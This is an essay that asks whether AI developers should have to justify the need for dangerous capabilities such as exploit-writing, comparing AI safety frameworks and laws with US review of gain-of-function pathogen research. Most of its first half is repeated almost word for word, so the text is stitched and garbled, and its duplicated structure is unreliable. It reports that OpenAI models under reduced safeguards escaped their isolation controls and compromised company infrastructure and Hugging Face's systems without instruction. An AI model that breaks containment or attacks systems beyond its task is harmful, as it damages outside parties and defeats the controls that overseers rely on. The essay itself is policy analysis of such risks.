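# Should AI developers have to justify the need for dangerous capabilities?

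## What developers would have to justify

A justification of need is an argument that a dangerous capability should exist at all. The developer would have to explain what the capability is for, why nothing less dangerous would serve, and why the benefit is worth the risk. For example, a developer might plan to train a model to find software flaws and write code that exploits them. It might say the model is for defenders who secure hospital networks, banks and power grids and want to find flaws before attackers do. Current rules mostly require such a developer to show that it can keep the model under control, and do not require it to show that defenders need a model that writes exploits.

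Real developers have already come close to this example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a person directing the individual steps. OpenAI has also made the argument about defenders. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), for an earlier coding model, says the company wanted to put the model's security skills in defenders' hands as widely as possible while hindering attackers. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The same paper concedes that these abilities also help criminals steal credentials and speed up attacks. Technology that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends is usually called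 dual use.

### How a model acquires an ability

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Prediction is its only task at this stage, but predicting accurately requires some working knowledge of whatever the text covers. If the collection includes programming manuals, bug reports and researchers' write-ups of past attacks, the model will learn something from all of them.

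The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI (2025), for example, says it trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the steps a model writes out as it works towards an answer.

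In the example, the developer's intentions would show in this second stage. Its engineers might collect thousands of programs with known flaws, put each one on a sealed test computer, and write a grader that gives points when the model reads a file it should have no access to. They could instead give points for describing the flaw, or for repairing it. Each choice produces a somewhat different model, and people make the choice before the company spends the computing power. So a developer can be asked to justify a fairly concrete plan to reward a model for doing a particular dangerous thing. Pretraining involves no plan this specific, since the developer mostly chooses a body of text and accepts whatever capabilities the model learns from it.

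### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if people lost control of the model. The threshold for "large-scale" is a matter of convention. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, uses a similar threshold for financial damage but a lower one for human harm, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

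The lists only partly overlap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research, including research on themselves. The document written for regulators covers cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four entries: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings (models that might sabotage the work people entrust to them), and automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI.

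Anthropic's table does not list cyberattack. The company says its risk reports will cover the listed threats at a minimum, so it may well assess cyberattack anyway, but a model built to exploit software would not cross one of the table's thresholds for that reason alone. The same model could reach the highest level under OpenAI's framework, as Astra did. Any rule that made developers justify dangerous capabilities would first have to settle which list applied, because the lists disagree on the running example.

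OpenAI has published its criteria for adding a capability to its list. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible route from it to severe harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at that scale and cost with the tools of around 2021. This last criterion tests for uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than with the means already available. OpenAI applies it to attackers. The same test could be applied to defenders, by measuring how much more they could do with an exploit-writing model than with the scanners, testing tools and weaker models they have now. A developer would need that measurement to justify the need for the capability, but OpenAI's framework does not require it.

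### Safe enough, and needed

The safety case is the main tool for showing that a dangerous model is under control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy" in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using such arguments to check compliance with future regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training rather than release. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, though the paper called that standard aspirational.

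OpenAI's proposal is demanding. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says the argument must cover three technical matters: the training meant to keep the model well behaved, the sealed environments it runs in, and the monitoring of what it does. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. These steps all address whether the run is safe.

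The developer in the example might satisfy those reviewers completely and still fail to show that the capability is needed. Suppose it trains the model on machines with no internet connection, guards the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it) as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic would, and lets only vetted security teams use it, with every session monitored. The reviewers find the remaining risk low and accept the safety case. But if the defenders would use the exploits to locate flaws and repair them, a model that finds flaws and proposes repairs might do the job without being taught to attack.

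A developer may also have a real need for a capability but fail the safety case. Suppose attackers are already using a comparable model on hospitals, and the hospitals' own staff cannot tell which of ten thousand reported flaws are exploitable without trying them. That is a decent argument for the capability, but the safety case still fails if the developer's security is so poor that a competent thief could copy the weights within a month.

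A developer's purpose matters even when it has a safety case for containing the model, because some risk remains, and how much risk people should accept depends partly on what they get in return. Containment also fails in practice, sometimes before release. OpenAI reports in its paper on cyber defenders that during internal security tests, its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The public bore a risk from a capability that the developer was still testing, which seems to me a strong reason to ask about need before training rather than at release.

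## What developers would have to justify

A justification of need is an argument that a dangerous capability should exist. It covers what the capability is for, why nothing less dangerous would serve, and why the benefit is worth the risk. For example, a developer might plan to train a model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. It might say the model is for the people who defend hospital networks, banks and power grids, so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Current rules mostly require such a developer to show that it can keep the model under control, and do not require it to show that defenders need a model that writes exploits.

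Real developers have already come close to this example. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a person directing the individual steps. OpenAI has also made the argument about defenders. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied an earlier coding model, said the company wanted to put the model's security skills in defenders' hands as widely as possible while hindering attackers. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last, but concedes that these abilities also help criminals steal credentials and speed up attacks. Technology that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends is usually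 called dual use.

### How a model acquires an ability

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. Prediction is its only task at this stage, but predicting accurately requires some working knowledge of whatever the text covers. If the collection includes programming manuals, bug reports and researchers' write-ups of past attacks, the model will learn something from all of them.

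The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI (2025), for example, says it trained its o3 and o4-mini models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

In the example, the developer's intentions would show during reinforcement learning. Its engineers might collect thousands of programs with known flaws, put each one on a sealed test computer, and write a grader that gives points when the model reads a file it should have no access to. They could instead give points for describing the flaw or repairing it. Each choice produces a somewhat different model, and the engineers choose before this training starts. So the developer can be asked to justify something fairly concrete,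 a plan to reward a model for doing a particular dangerous thing. Pretraining involves no plan that specific, since the developer mostly chooses a body of text and accepts whatever capabilities the model learns from it.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if people lost control of the model. The threshold for "large-scale" is a matter of convention. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, uses a similar financial threshold but a lower human one of thousands of people killed or gravely injured. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company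 wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, sets much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities overlap only partly. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research, including research on themselves. OpenAI's document for regulators covers cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four entries: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings (models that might sabotage the work people entrust to them), and automated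 research in fields such as weapons development and AI.

Anthropic's table has no entry for cyberattack. The company says its risk reports will cover the listed threats at a minimum, so it may well assess cyberattack anyway, but a model built to exploit software would not cross a threshold in the table for that reason alone. Under OpenAI's framework, the same model could reach the highest level, as Astra did. Any rule that made developers justify dangerous capabilities would first have to settle which list applied, because the two lists treat such a model differently.

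OpenAI has published its tests for adding a capability to its list. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be either immediate or beyond remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at that scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. This last test concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with existing tools. OpenAI applies it to attackers, but a developer could also apply it to defenders, by comparing what they could do with an exploit-writing model with what they can do now with scanners, testing tools and weaker models. A developer justifying the need for a capability would have to measure this uplift for defenders, which OpenAI's framework does not require.

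### Safe enough, and needed

The safety case is the main tool for showing that a dangerous model is under control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy" in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using such arguments to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) has since applied the idea to the earlier stage of training. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

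OpenAI's proposal is demanding. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the argument must cover the training meant to keep the model well behaved, the sealed environments it runs in, and the monitoring of what it does. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The whole process is about whether the run is safe.

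The developer in the example might satisfy those reviewers and still fail to show that the dangerous capability is needed. Suppose it trains the model on machines with no internet connection, guards the weights (the learned numbers needed to copy the model) against even well-funded thieves, and lets only vetted security teams use it, with every session monitored. The reviewers find the remaining risk low and accept the safety case. But if the defenders need the exploits to locate flaws and repair them, a model that finds flaws and proposes repairs might have done the job without being taught to attack.

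A developer can also show a real need for a capability but fail the safety case. Suppose attackers are already using a comparable model against hospitals, and hospital staff cannot tell which of ten thousand reported flaws are exploitable without trying them. That is a decent argument for the capability. But the safety case still fails if the developer's security is so poor that a competent thief could copy the weights within a month.

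A model's purpose is not just the developer's business, even if a safety case shows that the model is acceptably safe, because some risk remains and how much risk people should accept depends partly on what they get in return. Containment also fails in practice, sometimes before release. OpenAI reports that during internal security tests its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The capability harmed an outside company while the developer was still testing it, which is a good reason to raise the question of need before training rather than at release.

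A full justification would have three parts. First, the developer would state a purpose precisely enough that an outsider could later tell whether people were using the capability for something else. Second, it would show necessity, meaning that nothing less dangerous would achieve the same purpose. Third, and only after showing necessity, it would argue for proportionality, meaning that the benefit outweighs the harm. Reviewers of pathogen research and data protection authorities already ask the people they oversee versions of these questions.

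### Sought, foreseen and surprising capabilities

The running example is an easy case in one respect, because the developer openly wants the dangerous capability. The capability is a sought one, meaning that the developer deliberately trains for it. A developer that seeks a capability has a purpose by definition and can write it down before training starts. It can also compare real alternatives, such as the grader that rewards repairs.

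Now suppose another developer trains a model only to write and fix ordinary software. A model that understands a program well enough to fix it will often see how to break it. Exploit-writing is then a foreseen by-product capability, and the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by it, even though it never set an exploit task. Developers do sometimes foresee capabilities in this general way. OpenAI said that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest cyber level, and later gathered evidence that it had.

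When a dangerous capability is a foreseen by-product, as exploit-writing can be in a coding model, the developer has to say whether it could get the programming skill without the exploit-writing, or with less of it, to show necessity. Proportionality becomes much easier to argue, perhaps too easy, because the developer can weigh the value of the whole model against the risk from one part of it. A reviewer would want to know what the exploit-writing adds on its own.

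Some dangerous capabilities are by-products that nobody foresees. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that general-purpose models, which are trained for a wide range of tasks, had tended to show new abilities that were hard to forecast, including harmful ones their developers did not intend. How often this still happens is an empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal to the whole proposal. A developer cannot justify in advance a capability it does not know it is making. At most, a rule could require the developer to stop once it finds the capability and then justify keeping it.

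Developers can anticipate some dangerous capabilities if they look for them. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers test smaller, earlier models for warning signs, try to forecast the results of the planned training run, and repeat the tests at intervals during it. They said developers should delay or pause the run if the results are worrying enough. They also suggested that in a mature system, a risky run could require approval from an outside auditor or regulator.

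Developers could also game the boundaries. If they had to justify only the capabilities they sought, the developer in the example could avoid the rule by renaming its exploit tasks "advanced debugging". If they also had to justify by-products they foresaw, some might choose not to forecast at all. A workable rule would therefore have to cover what a competent developer should have foreseen, and require developers to look for it.

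### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to making developers justify a model's purpose. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, which includes the tasks it intends the model to perform and its key design choices, with the rationale for them. The company doesn't have to show that its reasons are good, so a developer that wrote "vulnerability research for defenders" would have stated an intended task. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the company must also control the risk by testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

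The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how companies can meet the duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company carries it out. OpenAI promises to document "a justification" for why the risks of each model in scope are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards until they are, or does not deploy the model. The document does not include a step for OpenAI to explain why it wanted the capability or what alternatives might have served the same purpose.

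California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers again have to state a purpose, but for the model as a whole and after it is finished. The developer in the example could do so in one line. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is also about managing and disclosing danger. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

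The companies' own frameworks go further than the laws on some points. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. This process starts after testers have found a capability in a model, which is too late to ask whether anyone should have trained for it.

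Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development of any model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra has reached that level, and its further development also depends on safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a deployment, it considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and what risk other companies' models already pose. These factors do not include the benefit or whether there is a less dangerous way to get it. OpenAI also says that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", which may often be true but takes the capability as given.

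The framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, keeps to the same concerns: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

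Anthropic comes closest to asking for a justification of need. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it promises to explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, which is a question of proportionality. If it judges the risk from the whole industry's models to be high, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little, it must also set out the benefits of keeping its existing models or of "advancing frontier capabilities". If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even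 as it decides to proceed.

Even so, Anthropic does not commit to showing that a less capable model, or one without a particular skill, would have failed to deliver the benefit. It would describe the benefits of its models or of frontier progress in general, so it would not have to justify exploit-writing separately. Its reports also cover models that the public or its staff are already using. If the developer in the example followed Anthropic's policy, it would not have to weigh the benefit of its exploit-writing model in public until some time after defenders had begun to rely on it.

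## How research that makes pathogens more dangerous is reviewed

From 2013, virologists who wanted US government money to make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals had to show that no safer method would answer the same question, a requirement that no AI law places on developers. The government later applied the same condition to other viruses that might cause a pandemic. In July 2026 it changed course and adopted a policy that bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

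These experiments belong to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial. The disputed kind makes a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. Scientists who do this work usually argue that they have to create the danger to defend against it. OpenAI makes much the same argument for models that can attack computer systems.

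### From a list of experiments to a funding pause

The American debate took its present form in 2004, when a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Someone had mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists three years earlier, and the committee asked which legitimate experiments might also help a bioterrorist. It named seven "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine useless, make a microbe resistant to drugs, or help it spread or escape detection. The committee wanted knowledgeable people to review such experiments before they started, but did not propose banning any.

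The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which in 2007 drew up its own seven categories of worrying research. With small changes in wording, these became the seven outcomes that define banned research in the 2026 policy.

Scientists' stated purposes were disputed from early on. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the current phase of the debate to 2005, when scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The scientists wrote that "historical curiosity" had driven the work. In a late revision of their paper, they added that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. They may well have meant this all along, but a reviewer can make little use of a purpose stated only after the work is finished.

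A bigger dispute followed over H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could travel through the air between cages. Ferrets were used because they catch and spread flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result by putting a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it, but two laboratories now had a kind of bird flu that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist in nature.

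Both groups said the work would protect the public because health officials could watch for the same mutations in birds. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted that the benefit was worth the risk, and argued that scientists could have learned much of what they wanted to know from safer experiments. NSABB asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after the researchers revised their papers. The journals published both papers in 2012.

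New rules came quickly, starting with a March 2012 policy that required agencies to review all federally funded studies of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 (Akst, *Risky Research Review*). An experiment needed special oversight if it used one of these agents and was likely to have one of seven listed effects. Flu researchers, who had voluntarily paused their H5N1 work, resumed it in January 2013. The next month, the government released two more documents (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). One set conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's, including the requirement that no feasible, less risky method exist.

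In the summer of 2014, the US government disclosed several accidents at its laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax without protection, another CDC laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause lasted more than three years.

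### The eight criteria of 2017

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. The framework implemented White House guidance from that January on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO), and people usually use that abbreviation for both the guidance and the framework.

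P3CO covered only research on "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and an enhanced one had been made more transmissible or more virulent. The review excluded strains found in nature and most work on disease surveillance and vaccine production.

HHS could recommend funding only if a proposal met eight criteria:

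1. Independent experts have reviewed the research and found it scientifically sound.
2. Reviewers can reasonably judge the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method would answer the same question at less risk.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
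6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly, so that society gets the benefit.
7. The funding arrangement lets the government and the institution manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion makes danger a condition of funding, which looks odd at first. The reasoning is that there is little point in preparing for a virus that would never harm anyone outside the laboratory, so any dangerous pathogen scientists create should at least resemble a threat people might face.

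The fifth criterion serves the same purpose as a safety case. The third and fourth require proportionality and necessity. A proposal had to meet all eight, so even a laboratory with faultless containment could lose its funding if a safer method existed.

The fourth criterion is weaker than it looks, because a safer method counts against a proposal only if it answers the same question equally well, and the researcher chooses the question. If a virologist asks which mutations let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, it is hard to think of an equally effective substitute for making such a virus, but there are dozens if the question is how to prepare for a flu pandemic. An AI developer facing the same test would presumably learn to ask narrow questions too.

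Klotz and Koblentz, members of a scientists' working group on arms control, called the 2017 criteria a reasonable set of principles but thought the government could strengthen the review itself.

### What the review caught

By early 2023, five years into the framework, HHS had reviewed three projects under it. The first two were H5N1 studies by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. HHS approved both, and the public learned of the approvals in 2019, when the journalist Jocelyn Kaiser reported them in *Science*.

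Perhaps hardly anyone proposed such experiments, especially after a long pause, or perhaps funding agencies referred few of the proposals to HHS. HHS saw a proposal only if the agency that wanted to fund it, in practice usually NIH, referred it. The agency first decided whether it could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in January 2023 that HHS had given agencies no standard for interpreting that phrase. The office also found that HHS shared too little with researchers, Congress and the public about how the review worked and what expertise the reviewers had.

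There is little evidence about how well a necessity test works in practice. The reviewers applied it three times, and HHS did not publish their reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers seriously looked for safer methods or took the researchers' word that there were none.

In February 2022, the government asked its advisers on the NSABB to evaluate both P3CO and the older dual-use policies. NSABB (2023) recommended a wider definition of the pathogens that should be reviewed. COVID-19 had shown the need for this. The virus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) pointed out in the *New York Times*, so a definition that required a pathogen to be highly virulent might have missed it.

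In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that merged the two systems. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists would have. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research. Universities worried more about the workload. COGR, an association of research institutions, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and types of experiment that need review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and their review committees.

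Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says the order also called for an immediate end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries that are of concern or lack adequate oversight, and a suspension of such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers that they should pause work meeting the order's definition.

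NIH paused 40 projects that year. About half were on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider the bacterium a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. Other paused projects did not use pathogens directly. They studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and the scientists involved could not understand why NIH had stopped them. P3CO had reviewed three projects in five years, while NIH stopped more than ten times as many in a few months under the executive order's definition. The amount of dangerous research seems unlikely to have changed that much.

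### The 2026 policy, step by step

The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
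2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resist useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 flu virus

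Research falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The ban therefore covers a virologist who tries to breed a more contagious virus, as well as one who is studying something else but runs a substantial risk of producing such a virus.

A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, could lead to one of the outcomes but is less likely to. For example, a laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to learn how the bacteria become resistant, which comes close to the third outcome. The government can fund research in this class after a review.

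The lead researcher first decides whether the project meets either definition, and attests to the decision in writing. If it might meet one, the researcher and a committee at the university do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. The committee needs at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. A designated official at the university certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

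The funding agency then checks the attestation and looks for dangerous research that the researcher missed or failed to declare. If the agency is considering funding the tuberculosis project, it asks the researcher and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it out of the banned class.

All of this goes to a single review body for the whole federal government. Its members are to include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and security and law enforcement specialists, and the government will publish their names. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, but the agency still decides whether to fund the research. Agency heads can request a 30-day review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the project is either critical to national security or needed in a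 declared health or agricultural emergency. To discourage researchers from simply declaring their work harmless, the body can audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year.

Researchers still have obligations after they receive funding. The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the risk increases, the researcher has to stop and notify the agency, within 24 hours if the work may have crossed into the banned class. So the tuberculosis laboratory would have to stop if its bacteria turned out to be more contagious than expected. A similar rule could cover AI capabilities that nobody foresees.

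An agency can penalise violations by withdrawing current funding and barring a researcher or a whole institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected danger is enough to incur these penalties. Funding contracts must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, so an institution that makes a false attestation could face a fraud claim.

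The ban applies only to federal funding. Universities that receive federal money must also look for dangerous research funded by other sources and report it each year, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Going further would probably take an act of Congress.

The policy's review body was due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy's date. 虎嗅网 gives the deadline as 26 October, which fits a count of 90 days from the policy's public release. Guidance from the funding agencies was due 120 days after the policy's date, in mid-November. As of early December, there was no public sign of either. One passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, so they could perhaps argue that they have until January.

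NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice to researchers, keeps the suspended projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. A tuberculosis researcher whose funding stopped in 2025 has probably waited more than a year without a chance to justify the work to the new body. Any AI rule that paused training until a reviewer approved it would need to have the reviewer in place first.

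### A ban in place of a justification

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as NSABB's 2007 categories, but the government now uses them differently. NSABB used them to identify research that needed closer review. Its second category covered work that disrupts immunity or a vaccine "without clinical and/or agricultural justification". The 2026 version omits that phrase. Research with a good clinical justification used to fall outside the category, but now the justification counts only if reviewers consider it elsewhere.

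A footnote to the policy's definition of the banned class acknowledges that some of this research will help to develop medicines and other countermeasures, and says that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm to society. This makes the ban less absolute than it first appears, because a reviewer might decide that a project's benefits keep it out of the class altogether. But the policy also states at the outset that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance", so the government has already made the judgement about proportionality for those cases.

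The policy has no successor to P3CO's fourth criterion and does not require anyone to check whether a safer method would answer the same question. The closest provision is the requirement to modify an experiment so that it stays out of the banned class, which may often push scientists towards safer methods. But a project that is already outside the class can go ahead even if a much safer one would do just as well. The word "necessary" appears as a condition only in the rules for emergency reviews, where meeting it helps a project get a faster answer.

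A ban has advantages over case-by-case justification. Scientists can nearly always describe some benefit, and the agencies that judge their descriptions often want to fund the work. The H5N1 experiments that started the dispute passed the 2017 review. If the government thinks making bird flu airborne is never worth the risk, banning it is simpler and more honest than inviting applications and hoping the reviewers refuse them.

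The trouble with a ban is that the argument becomes mainly about whether research fits the definition, and the reasons for doing it become secondary. Under P3CO, the tuberculosis laboratory would have had a chance to explain why it needed resistant bacteria, if the review had covered tuberculosis. Under the new policy, its best strategy is to argue that resistant bacteria would not have significant consequences for society, or that the risk of producing them is not "substantial". With an AI model that writes exploits, people would similarly argue about whether the exploits were good enough to count as dangerous, and nobody would ask whether defenders needed them.

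The policy's ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, instead of barring funds for it. So a federally funded team could train a model to design a more transmissible virus, and the policy would not require it to explain why. Exempting most computational research makes sense if making a pathogen is much harder than designing one, but it makes less sense the more a model can help with making the pathogen.

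### Too vague, too broad or too lax

Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, is unsure what the government has decided. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the ways officials could carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

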